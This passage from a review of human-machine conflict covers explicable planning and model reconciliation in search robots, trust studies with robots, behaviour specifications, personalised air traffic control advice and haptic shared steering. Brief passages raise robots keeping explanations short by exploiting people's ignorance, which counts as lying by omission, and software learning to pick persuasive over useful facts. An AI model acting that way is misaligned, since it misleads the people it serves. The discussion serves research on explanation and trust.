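| Clear the corridor | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Take the detour without explaining | 9 | 0 | 7 | 16 |
| Take the detour and explain | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The robot should take the detour and explain it. More generally, if an explanation costs e and the surprise penalty is s, the three totals are 14, 9 + s and 9 + e. Which choice wins depends on how e and s compare with each other and with 5, the extra cost of clearing the corridor:

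- Explaining wins when e is below both 5 and s.
- Saying nothing about the detour wins when s is below both 5 and e.
- Clearing the corridor wins when e and s are both above 5.

For example, if the radio link is so poor that explaining carries a penalty of 8, the robot should clear the corridor. If the commander is busy with another robot and would hardly notice the detour, s might be only 0.5, and the robot should take the detour without explaining it.

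*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) reports a similar switch in a simulated search-and-rescue task. When the researchers raised the penalty for sending a message from 1 to 100, the planner chose a different route that would not have been the best one on its own. The new plan also used actions that are informative in themselves. For example, an onlooker who sees the robot open a door learns that the door is unlocked without needing a message.

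Sometimes no plan fully matches the person's expectations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a search robot whose commander expected a route that no longer existed. The robot could stay closer to the commander's expectations by clearing rubble from another corridor, which still required explaining one change to the map, or it could take its own best route and explain three.

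The hardest part of using this framework is choosing the numbers, because energy, radio messages and surprise have no common unit. Chakraborti and colleagues count corrections, and they acknowledge that this ignores how hard an explanation is to understand.

The total also leaves out whether the person ends up with true beliefs. In the invented example, clearing the corridor or explaining the detour leaves the commander with a correct map. After an unexplained detour, her map is still wrong, and she may send a firefighter to the blocked corridor. If other people's safety depends on her map, the robot should explain the detour even when it hardly surprises her.

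### Tests with maps of a damaged building

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas with people in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first of two studies, 22 participants played the robot. They had an accurate map and a route, and had to convince a teammate with an outdated map that the route was the best one. Each participant explained 12 routes by correcting the teammate's map.

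The 12 people who had no limit on what they could say mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the smallest complete ones. People can therefore produce minimal explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them when the full list is short. Both groups were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some participants also compared the route with a specific alternative and said what taking it would involve. If the teammate has only one other route in mind, an explanation that addresses it can be shorter than one that rules out every alternative.

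In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation before answering. Most of those who did gave the right answer, and a majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. When the explanation was complete, the plan was always the best one, so participants could have been right every time by approving the plan without understanding the explanation. Better evidence comes from a few maps on which some participants received a partial explanation, which showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best. These participants usually judged the plan correctly too, so they must have paid some attention to what the explanation said.

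Participants asked for fewer explanations when the plan was explicable, but they still asked for one about a third of the time, even though these plans were by definition already the best ones on their own maps. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this happened because people can't always work out the best route and because the scoring made them cautious. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Asking therefore raised their expected score if it lowered the risk of a wrong answer by more than about 7 percentage points (5 ÷ 70).

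The study also shows how expensive it can be to avoid explanations.

| Type of plan | Average plan cost | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | 0 |

The average plan cost was almost three times as high for explicable plans as for the robot's best plans. Most of the increase came from eliminating the last correction, although the averages cover partly different maps, so they are not strictly comparable. In a task like this, a robot would be justified in never explaining anything only if its radio link were very poor.

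### When the robot misjudges what the person believes

In these map studies, the researchers knew what each participant's map showed. A real robot has to guess, and a wrong guess usually does more harm when the robot changes its plan than when it explains. If the commander in the invented example already knows about the rubble, an unnecessary explanation wastes 1 unit, while clearing the corridor wastes 5 and puzzles her, because she expected the detour.

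A robot that is unsure what a person believes can give an explanation that works for every possibility. In one example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, the robot is uncertain about four parts of a human commander's model, which makes 16 possible models. Three corrections make its plan look best in all of them, but one tells her something she already knows. Redundant information can annoy people and may reduce their trust.

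The robot can also first ask the commander what her map shows at the corridor, then explain only if necessary. In the invented example, let p be the probability that she thinks the corridor is open, and suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Invented example | Average total |
|---|---|
| Take the detour without explaining | 9 + 7p |
| Ask, then explain if necessary | 9.5 + p |
| Explain without asking | 10 |

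If p is below about 8%, the robot should say nothing. If p is between 8% and 50%, it should ask a question, and if p is higher, it should explain straight away. The question has to be neutral, because asking her whether she knew that rubble was blocking the corridor would already give her the explanation.

Asking can also reveal that the person accepts the plan for the wrong reason. Suppose the commander approves of the detour only because she wrongly thinks the corridor is on fire. The plan already looks best to her, so a robot that gives the smallest explanation needed says nothing and leaves her mistake uncorrected. The book acknowledges that using people's ignorance to keep explanations short could count as lying by omission.

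A recent system for assistive robots does without a full estimate of the person's model and starts from her question instead. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. The robot is a wheelchair with an arm, for people with severe motor impairments. Suppose the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model then checks in turn:

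1. whether the robot's database includes such an object
2. whether the robot can in fact grasp the cup already
3. whether the robot has located the cup in the room
4. whether grasping it requires something else first.

The answers show where the user's model and the robot's differ, and the robot explains that difference.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open the microwave because the microwave is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the robot's model. This ability matters because model reconciliation, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, only changes the person's model to bring it closer to the robot's. If the robot's model is wrong, even a perfect explanation passes the error on to her. Letting the user overwrite the robot's model creates the opposite risk, since she may be mistaken.

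Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users. The experimenters operated the real robot themselves in a pilot, and it answered all their questions correctly. They then ran 40 short episodes three times each in simulation.

| What the system had to do | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot had not located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which requirement of an action was missing | 11 | 78.8% |
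| The same, with a dictionary of unusual terms | 11 | 92.4% |
| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

The dictionary helped because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. The accuracy figures average the judgements of one researcher and the language model that had produced the answers. The two agreed closely, but neither was independent. The results show that the system can usually find the relevant difference between the models. Besch and colleagues say that a user study should test whether people find the explanations helpful.

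### True corrections that people reject

Model reconciliation also assumes that people believe what the robot tells them. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can You Handle The Truth?* with 98 people and the robot Pepper. Each participant had a secret sequence of three colours, which the robot had to work out. Participants watched a red, a green and a blue ball go into three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were away, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. During the game, participants asked for the balls in the order of their sequence, and Pepper pointed to a box each time.

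Pepper's software tracked which of the six possible arrangements each participant believed was current. Pepper told 50 participants when their belief was out of date. With the other 48, it went along with their mistake.

Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction. Some of the others said they were surprised and suspicious, or that they trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several thought the robot would have been more persuasive if it had explained what might have happened to the balls. Their scepticism was reasonable, since they had seen where the balls went and had no reason to suspect a swap. The robot had supplied the fact missing from their model, the location of the balls, but had not mentioned the swap that would have made it believable. Hellou and colleagues suggest that the robot could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. In the planning framework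 this sentence would be superfluous, because a person needs only the location of the balls to find the best plan.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot, in how warm or competent they found it, or in how well they thought it had taken their beliefs into account. With about 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences. Also, most people in the first group had rejected the correction, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a successful correction affects trust. The 8 who accepted it gave the robot higher ratings for moral trustworthiness than the 42 who didn't, but they may have trusted the robot more from the start.

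### Empty corrections that people accept

People can also accept a correction that contains no information. For *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust in a Faulty Robot*, Rossi, Andriella and colleagues had 123 visitors to a festival in Barcelona play a guessing game with a robot controlled by a hidden operator. In the first round, an actor lied to the robot about when a book was published, and for some visitors the robot appeared to notice the lie. In the last round, visitors chose between two publication dates for another book. Whichever date they chose, the robot said they were wrong and invited them to change their answer.

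About 76% of visitors changed their answers when the robot disagreed, including people who had been right. The robot would have disagreed with either answer, so its disagreement was not evidence about the book. Visitors rated the robot as more reliable if it had noticed the actor's lie, but this made no significant difference to how many of them changed their answers.

An earlier experiment did find such a difference. In *When Would You Trust a Robot?* (Mou, Ruocco and colleagues, 2021), participants first watched a video of Pepper either passing or failing a false-belief test. They then chose between two prices for each of 16 household objects. Pepper disagreed about the same eight objects, whichever price they chose. People who had seen Pepper pass the test switched to its price 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen it fail.

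The test did not measure Pepper's knowledge of prices, so if the effect is real, a robot that seems to understand minds can influence people on matters it has shown no knowledge of. But the evidence is weak. Mou and colleagues analysed data from only 29 people, and their p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.09.

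Most of Hellou's participants rejected a true correction, while most of Rossi's accepted an empty one. The most likely reason is that Hellou's participants had seen the balls go into the boxes, whereas Rossi's were guessing a date they didn't know. In both cases, how sure people already were seems to have mattered more than whether the robot was right. This is a problem for designers who judge explanations by how many people accept them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes software that learns which messages people find satisfactory when the robot has no estimate of their model. The messages have to agree with the robot's own model, but the software could still learn to choose the most persuasive facts over the most useful ones. To find out whether an explanation informs people, researchers should ask them to predict the robot's behaviour in new situations, including some in which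 the robot is wrong.

### Published rules for how AI models should behave

A robot can explain a plan to one person, but language model developers have millions of users. Some publish a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how their models should act. A user who reads it can correct her expectations before she starts, for instance by learning whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict.

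As an explanation, a specification is closer to a full list of differences than to the shortest list a user needs. Every reader gets the same document, so a user may have trouble finding the one sentence that would correct their mistake. The document also describes what the developer wants the model to do, so a user who relies on it will have false expectations if training has not fully succeeded.

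How a reader predicts a model's behaviour from such a document also depends on how specific it is. She can read off what an answer will look like from a rule about format. But if the document gives only general values such as honesty or care, she has to work out what a sensible agent with those values would do, which is Dennett's intentional stance. That prediction will fail if the model weighs the values differently from how she would, or doesn't act sensibly on them.

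Nobody seems to have tested whether reading a behaviour specification helps users predict what a model will do. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Thellman and Ziemke told people in advance what a robot could perceive, but the results were inconclusive.

Researchers could test this directly by giving half of the participants the relevant passage of the Model Spec, asking everyone to predict how the model will respond to a set of unusual requests, and comparing the predictions with its actual responses. The set should include some requests on which the model departs from the document. If participants who read the passage predict those responses less accurately than participants who didn't, the specification has made them trust the model too much.

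## Automated advice that copies the user's own solutions

Designers can try to make a machine do what its user would do herself, rather than what she expects of it. Researchers have tested this idea in air traffic control, where experts often solve the same problem differently and have a history of rejecting automated advice.

### Many ways to keep two aircraft apart

An en-route controller handles aircraft that are cruising between airports. She guides each one through her part of the sky to its exit point, keeping it at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically from every other aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to break both limits at once, they are in an aircraft conflict, and she has to redirect at least one of them.

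Suppose two aircraft at the same height are approaching the same point at right angles. The controller can turn either one to pass behind the other, turn both a little, slow one down, or send one to a different height. All of these work, but they differ in how far the aircraft have to fly, how much room is left between them, and how closely she has to watch them afterwards.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) suggests that air traffic controllers have rejected some automated tools because the tools solved aircraft conflicts differently from how they would have. A European tool called CORA tried to avoid this by offering a short list of solutions based on controllers' common strategies. In small tests, controllers spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they liked. Their preferences also varied by workplace. Controllers in Lisbon favoured turns, while those in Malmö favoured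 changes of height.

Westin therefore proposed fitting the advice to the individual. Strategic conformance is the match between a machine's way of solving a problem and the individual user's. It covers both the solution and the apparent reasoning behind it. For example, a controller may turn one aircraft behind another because the first is slower. If a machine recommends the same turn, she can't see its reasons but may assume they match hers.

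Conformance is different from explicability. A controller may expect a computer to recommend the shortest detour but prefer a longer one that leaves more room. Advice to take the shortest detour would then match her expectations but not her own way of working.

### Replays in disguise

To test strategic conformance properly, researchers needed a machine that solved aircraft conflicts exactly as a given controller would. No such machine existed, so the MUFASA project used recordings of the controllers' own solutions.

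Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved aircraft conflicts by hand in a simulator. About three weeks later, they came back and worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its recommendations were replays of the controller's own solution to the same conflict. The other half were a colleague's solution, which also worked but involved a different aircraft, or a different type or direction of manoeuvre. The researchers rotated the traffic and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

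Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned aircraft conflict. Controllers could change an aircraft's direction and speed but not its height. The recommendation appeared on the radar display, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Westin reports these results:

| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.234 | −0.234 |
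| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. The controllers rejected less advice when it matched their own solutions, so there was less human-machine conflict.

The amount of traffic made almost as much difference. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate therefore does not show that controllers thought carefully about the advice and found it good.

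The experiment also has trouble separating a preference for one's own solutions from a preference for good ones. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the planned aircraft conflicts made some solutions better than others, for instance because they required a shorter detour. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers choose the better of two solutions and four choose the worse one. Each controller's own solution is then the better one in 12 cases out of 16, while the contrasting solution is the better one in only four. If everyone accepts the better solution 80% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time, whoever it came from, the acceptance rates will be

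own solution: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%

colleague's solution: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%.

These invented figures are close to the real ones, even though nobody in the example cares whether the advice matches their own style. To rule out this explanation, researchers would also have to offer each controller the solution most of her colleagues prefer.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

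The controllers, who believed they were judging a machine's advice, rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections out of 256, or 23.8%, while Westin's thesis reports 64, or 25%.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible reasons in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Controllers might solve the same aircraft conflict differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against advice from machines, or the display might not have helped them understand the advice. The researchers recruited 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, and split them into even smaller groups for some tests.

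To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same right-angled aircraft conflict four times, again in disguise. Seven consistently steered one aircraft behind the other, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. Because the only controllers counted as inconsistent had split their choices evenly, making the same choice three times out of four was apparently enough to count as consistent. A controller choosing by coin toss would meet that standard 62.5% of the time, so if all 14 had chosen that way, about nine would be expected to appear consistent, compared with the 11 the researchers found.

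The evidence that controllers have habits is somewhat better. Ten of the 14 solved the aircraft conflict the same way all four times by at least one of four classifications, although using several classifications makes a match more likely. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller may therefore have a general preference, such as steering one aircraft behind the other, without caring much about the details. A replay copies every detail of one past solution, including any she would choose differently today.

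The test for bias against machines involved only the five experienced controllers. The researchers told them that some recommendations came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so acceptance could barely differ between the two sources. Two said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Afterwards, the group rated the supposedly human advice as closer to how they would have solved the problem, even though both sources had offered the same solutions. But two of the five had no preference on any question, so this result comes from the other three.

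The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. They found the more detailed one easier to understand, but it made no difference to how much advice they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's style (66.7%). Westin and colleagues describe this as a replication of the first experiment, but the difference was not significant.

Inconsistency is still the most plausible reason controllers rejected replays of their own solutions, but the follow-up did not show that it was the cause. To show that, researchers would have to check whether the least consistent controllers reject the most replays.

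### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, added the comparison with colleagues' preferences that MUFASA lacked. Westin, Borst and colleagues reported the results in 2022 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They analysed data from 32 of the 34 controllers who took part (18 from a simulation in Italy and 14 from one in Sweden). The controllers averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden, compared with 2.5 for the MUFASA controllers at Shannon.

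The controllers first solved six aircraft conflicts six times each. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice came from software that ignored the controllers' preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

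The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each controller as well, but they had too few examples. Instead, they looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to an aircraft conflict and based the personal advice on them. The experiment therefore tested whether controllers like personal advice, but not whether a machine can learn to give it.

The researchers also varied the advice's transparency, meaning how much the display revealed about it. At the lowest level, the display showed only the recommended direction. The middle level added a diagram of the directions and speeds that would lead to an aircraft conflict, and the highest added a written explanation that included how far apart the two aircraft would pass.

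Both simulations used the same two aircraft conflicts, with paths that crossed at 68° and 134°. The controllers rated how much they agreed with each recommendation.

| Simulation | Aircraft conflict | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | Optimised advice higher than personal and group advice |
| Italy | 134° | No overall difference |
| Sweden | 68° | Personal and optimised advice higher than group advice |
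| Sweden | 134° | Personal and group advice higher than optimised advice |

Personal advice did better in Sweden than in Italy. In the Swedish 68° scenario, controllers agreed with personal advice as much as with optimised advice, but they generally accepted the personal advice unchanged and often adjusted the optimised advice slightly. In the Italian 68° scenario, they mostly accepted the optimised advice unchanged and adjusted the other two kinds.

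In that scenario, the Italian controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of solving the problem than the personal advice, possibly because the personal advice did not capture how they worked. Westin and colleagues point out that they had only six examples per controller for each aircraft conflict, and that most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart the two aircraft would pass.

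The similarity ratings may also be unreliable. Controllers gave them at the same time as their agreement ratings, and a controller who likes a solution may conclude that she would have chosen it herself. The people who made tea with a robot seem to have made a similar mistake when they rated the movements they found easiest to work with as the ones they had expected.

### How much room controllers like to leave

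The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries. In Italy, it came 20 seconds into the scenario, recommended a small turn and aimed for the aircraft to pass about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles, more than twice the required minimum. The Swedish controllers may have had good reasons to dislike advice that came late and left more room than necessary, so the results do not show that Italian controllers prefer optimised advice and Swedish ones prefer personal advice.

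To examine this preference for room more closely, Westin and colleagues split the controllers in each scenario into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice's target. In the Italian 134° scenario with the most detailed display, the closer half typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In the corresponding Swedish scenario, the closer half typically changed it by 1.05 nautical miles and the other half by 3.24.

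This analysis avoids the problem with the similarity ratings, because the researchers recorded the controllers' preferred separation weeks before giving them advice. But it compared groups of only seven or nine people. With seven measures, three displays and four scenarios, there were 84 possible comparisons, about four of which would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of them the closer half responded better to the advice. The measures are related, so the ten results aren't independent, but together they are reasonable evidence that controllers respond better to advice that keeps about the same separation as they would.

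Westin and colleagues' main results do not support their broader conclusion that "personalization helps in making an AI-based advisory system more acceptable". Agreement with personal advice was significantly higher than with optimised advice in one scenario out of four, and significantly lower in another. Personal advice also beat group advice in only one scenario, so an adviser that follows common practice might often do as well.

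The results better support a more modest proposal in the same paper, which is to let controllers set their preferred separation and have the software optimise the rest. This would need much less data than modelling each controller's whole style.

### More information and less agreement

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice when the display showed more information about it. They found no main effect of transparency, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134° scenario, more information increased agreement with group advice but reduced agreement with both personal and optimised advice.

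Their explanation is that the additional information made it easier for controllers to see how much separation the advice would leave, so those who preferred a different separation could object to it. Model reconciliation would have the same limitation, because it can correct a controller's beliefs about the machine's goal without making her share it. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help people make an informed decision, which may be to reject the advice.

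Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into guidelines. They conclude that personalised advice with little transparency brought the greatest benefits, and that a system doesn't need to be transparent "as long as the system is doing the right thing". But they use "the right thing" to mean advice that matches the controller's own approach, which can be wrong. A controller who agrees with mistaken advice would need information about it to notice the mistake.

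Their guidelines also recommend that software aim mainly for the best solution rather than for personalisation, while taking the controller's preferences into account where appropriate and explaining any departure from them. This advice is more sensible than the claim about transparency, although MAHALO did not test such a system.

### Newer tools for controllers

Researchers have since tried to combine personal and optimised advice. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues in which software scored possible solutions for efficiency and similarity to the controller's usual behaviour. Controllers liked the most similar solution best, a compromise between similarity and efficiency almost as much, and the most efficient solution less. If this result holds up, designers could gain some efficiency without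 losing much acceptance.

The survey also describes the same group's comparison of two controllers. The more consistent one accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to her own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted her colleague's solutions when they seemed more efficient. This may mean that conformance matters more to experienced controllers, but a sample of two is too small to establish that. The larger experiments do not show this pattern, since the clearest preference for matching advice came from the relatively inexperienced controllers in MUFASA.

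Personal models also need a lot of data. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 aircraft conflicts to model these two controllers, but the models could recommend only turns. Many controllers prefer to change an aircraft's height, so a useful model would need even more examples.

Several newer projects imitate controllers in general instead of one individual. Unmanned Airspace reported on a trial in March 2025 in which eight controllers worked with advice from an AI system trained on real controllers' decisions and with advice based on expert judgement. The organisers had not yet released results. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that follows the reasoning of expert controllers and explains its recommendations. The tool also checks whether each manoeuvre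 would still work if the controller took 15 or 30 seconds to act on it. Neither project has yet shown that imitating controllers makes them more likely to accept advice.

Another approach is to show controllers their options and let them choose. In 2024, a control centre in Maastricht introduced a display that shows which directions and speeds would keep an aircraft clear of others. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) extends the idea to software that finds routes with several turns, though they have not tested the software with controllers. A display like this can accommodate a controller's personal style without modelling it, and can still show her that the turn she has in mind is unsafe.

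### Advice that cannot correct its user

If a machine always recommends what the controller would have done anyway, it can save her time but cannot improve her decisions. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance will sometimes reproduce human errors.

An invented example shows how much protection this can remove. Suppose a controller chooses between two turns, only one of which is safe, and she is right 90% of the time. An adviser is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. In 100 such decisions, she will make ten mistakes on average, and the adviser will disagree with her in nine of them. It will also disagree with her in nine cases where she is right, so she will have to check 18 decisions to find nine mistakes.

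When the two agree, the probability that they are right is

0.9 × 0.9 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 98.8%.

If the adviser is a perfect copy of the controller, it will never disagree with her, so it won't reveal any of her ten mistakes. Its agreement gives her no new evidence, so the probability that she is right remains 90%. If she thinks the advice is independent, she may become more confident without any new reason to be.

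Conformance can therefore cause overtrust. Westin warns that it can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. Conformance also removes the useful conflicts between human and machine, those in which the machine is right.

Personalised advice can also cause problems between controllers. They often work in pairs and hand over traffic to each other, so they need to understand each other's plans. Training encourages them to work in similar ways, but advice that reinforces each controller's habits could make handovers harder.

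Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice that closely matches the controller's style and gradually making it more efficient as she comes to trust the system. This could help because controllers may need to use a system before they trust it, and may be unwilling to use it without that trust. But the early advice would only show that the system can copy her, not that its advice is right when it differs from what she would do. She would also have learned to accept its advice just as it began to depart from her own solutions. She should at least know when the system stops copying her, so that she can check its advice more carefully.

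## Shared steering and automated cars among human drivers

An air traffic controller who dislikes a recommendation can reject it, but a driver whose car helps to steer has to push back. In haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch), she keeps her hands on the wheel while a motor adds its own torque, or turning force. She can feel what the automatic controller is doing and overrule it. Because a wheel turns only left or right, researchers can measure human-machine conflict by checking whether the two torques have opposite directions, that is, whether

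driver's torque × controller's torque < 0.

### How a controller helps to steer

The controller needs a reference path, the line along the road that it steers towards. The usual choice is the middle of the lane. If the car leaves the path, the controller pushes it back with a feedback torque,

feedback = a × distance from the path + b × difference in direction,

where a and b set the strength of the push. Some controllers add a feedforward torque,

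feedforward = c × steering angle needed to follow the path at this point.

Feedforward turns the wheel into a curve even when the car is exactly on the path and there is nothing to correct.

Many drivers cut corners, which brings them into conflict with a controller that follows the lane centre. Suppose a driver takes a right-hand curve slightly to the right of the centre, and holding the car in the curve takes 2 newton metres (Nm) of torque to the right. The controller pushes left with 0.5 Nm to bring her back to the centre, so she has to push right with 2.5 Nm, which is more than she would need without the controller.

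| Invented example | Controller's torque | Driver's torque | Measured conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0 | 2 Nm right | No |
| Lane-centre path, feedback only | 0.5 Nm left | 2.5 Nm right | Yes |
| Lane-centre path, feedback and feedforward | 0.5 Nm left + 1.2 Nm right = 0.7 Nm right | 1.3 Nm right | No |
| The driver's own path, feedback and feedforward | 1.2 Nm right | 0.8 Nm right | No |

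Adding feedforward to the lane-centre path makes the measured conflict disappear, although the controller's path still differs from the driver's. The feedback still pushes the driver the wrong way, but the stronger feedforward outweighs it. A fall in measured conflict therefore doesn't prove that the two paths now match.

### Feedforward or a more human path

Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, tested a controller that combines feedforward with a human-like path. They called it the Four-Design-Choice controller because engineers can separately set its path, feedback, feedforward and authority (how stiffly the wheel resists being overruled). At Delft University of Technology, 16 people aged 23 to 28 drove a simulator at 86 km/h through left and right curves. On the first day they drove without help, and the researchers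 fitted a driver model to their average path. On the second day they drove under three conditions: without help, with the new controller following this average path, and with an older controller that used only feedback towards the lane centre.

With the new controller, conflicts occurred 2.3 times less often than with the older one. Drivers used 3.2 times less torque than with the older controller and 2.8 times less than with no controller. In right-hand curves, the older controller made them work harder than no controller at all, as in the invented example. But drivers did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than either alternative.

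Most of the improvement probably came from feedforward. The two controllers' feedback torques were about equally strong, especially in right-hand curves, so the main difference drivers felt was the extra push into the curve. Scholtens and colleagues compare feedback to a teacher who corrects every small deviation and feedforward to one who shows the way. They take the low driver torque as a sign that people accepted the help, which is reasonable because anyone who disliked it could have resisted. But some of the reduction is automatic, because the motor supplies part of the torque.

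It is less clear whether the human-like path helped. There were fewer conflicts in left-hand curves than in right-hand ones, even though the model matched people's average path less closely there (to within 17 centimetres, compared with 4 centimetres in right-hand curves). Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the poorly fitting path happened to support the way drivers wanted to enter left-hand curves, and that supporting this first movement matters more than copying the whole path.

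However, the older controller also had fewer conflicts in left-hand curves, even though it steered towards the lane centre. A simpler explanation is that drivers approached these curves from the right side of the lane. Any controller that brings a car back from the right steers left, which is also the direction of the curve.

The new controller changed the path and added feedforward at the same time, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. Ghys (2020), in *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*, varied them separately, with four paths and two levels of feedforward. The higher level of feedforward reduced conflict by up to 87% and got better ratings. Drivers also consistently had less conflict with a path fitted to them personally.

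### Fitting the path to one driver

A personal path is the steering equivalent of strategic conformance. Scholtens's master's thesis (2018), *Reducing conflicts in Haptic Shared Control during curve negotiation*, compared a personal path with the average path. It appears to describe the same 16 drivers as the paper, so the two count as one experiment. Conflict and driver torque did not differ significantly between the two paths, and usefulness and satisfaction scores were only marginally higher with the personal path.

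Only the personal version scored significantly better than the older controller and unaided driving, which led Scholtens to call it promising. But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two versions. Two versions may be almost equally good even if one beats a rival significantly and the other narrowly fails to.

This was also a weak test of personal tuning, because on the second day the personal paths were not significantly closer to people's unaided driving than the average path was. The model assumed that everyone enters a curve from the lane centre, so it could not represent drivers who approached from one side. Similarly, the personal advice in the MAHALO project did not reflect how some air traffic controllers worked.

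Personal tuning may still matter a lot to a few people. On a scale from −2 to 2, one driver rated the personal version 2 for both usefulness and satisfaction, and the average version 0.75 for usefulness and 0.2 for satisfaction. This driver said the average version seemed to intervene in peaks. But some drivers whose personal path fitted well preferred the average one.

Drivers also change their paths when a controller helps them steer. With the older controller, Scholtens's participants stayed closer to the lane centre than they did alone. With both new versions they tended to cut corners more, and the remaining conflicts were in the opposite direction, with drivers pushing back towards the centre. The feedforward may have been too strong, carrying them further inside the curve than they wanted.

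*The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control* (De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues, 2016) also found, in a repetitive hand-movement task with 12 people, that personal paths reduced conflict but did not remove it, because people's preferred movements shifted under guidance. Updating the path after every attempt reduced conflict more, whether or not the first path had been personal.

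A car that kept updating in this way could learn its driver's bad habits. If the driver cuts a corner a little more each week and the controller follows, neither will correct the other. Scholtens therefore proposes a limit on personalisation, beyond which some conflict between driver and controller would be unavoidable.

### How strong the help should be

Huijsing (2022), in *Haptic steering support*, gave all 18 participants the same path, which cut corners moderately, and varied only the feedforward, from level 0 (no support) to level 1 (the controller could take the curves by itself). Total conflict was 70% lower at levels 0.92 and 1 than at 0.25. Drivers' effort, measured as squared torque summed over time, was 81% lower at level 1 than without support. Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, give the same figures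 and conclude that drivers prefer a high level.

People made more effort with weak support (level 0.25) than when they drove alone. The feedback was already correcting them, but there was too little feedforward to help them round the curve. Above level 0.75, conflict did not fall significantly further, though satisfaction still rose.

The 70% figure probably overstates the improvement. Huijsing ignored any driver torque below a tenth of the controller's highest torque. Stronger feedforward raises this threshold, so a small push that counted as conflict at level 0.25 might not count at level 1. Huijsing acknowledges that this definition makes conflict on straight roads easier to register at low feedforward levels.

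Measured conflict was also only loosely related to drivers' ratings of the support. The correlations were between −0.34 and −0.44, so conflict accounted for about 12% to 19% of the variation in those ratings. People may object more to a short push at the wrong moment than to a long, gentle disagreement.

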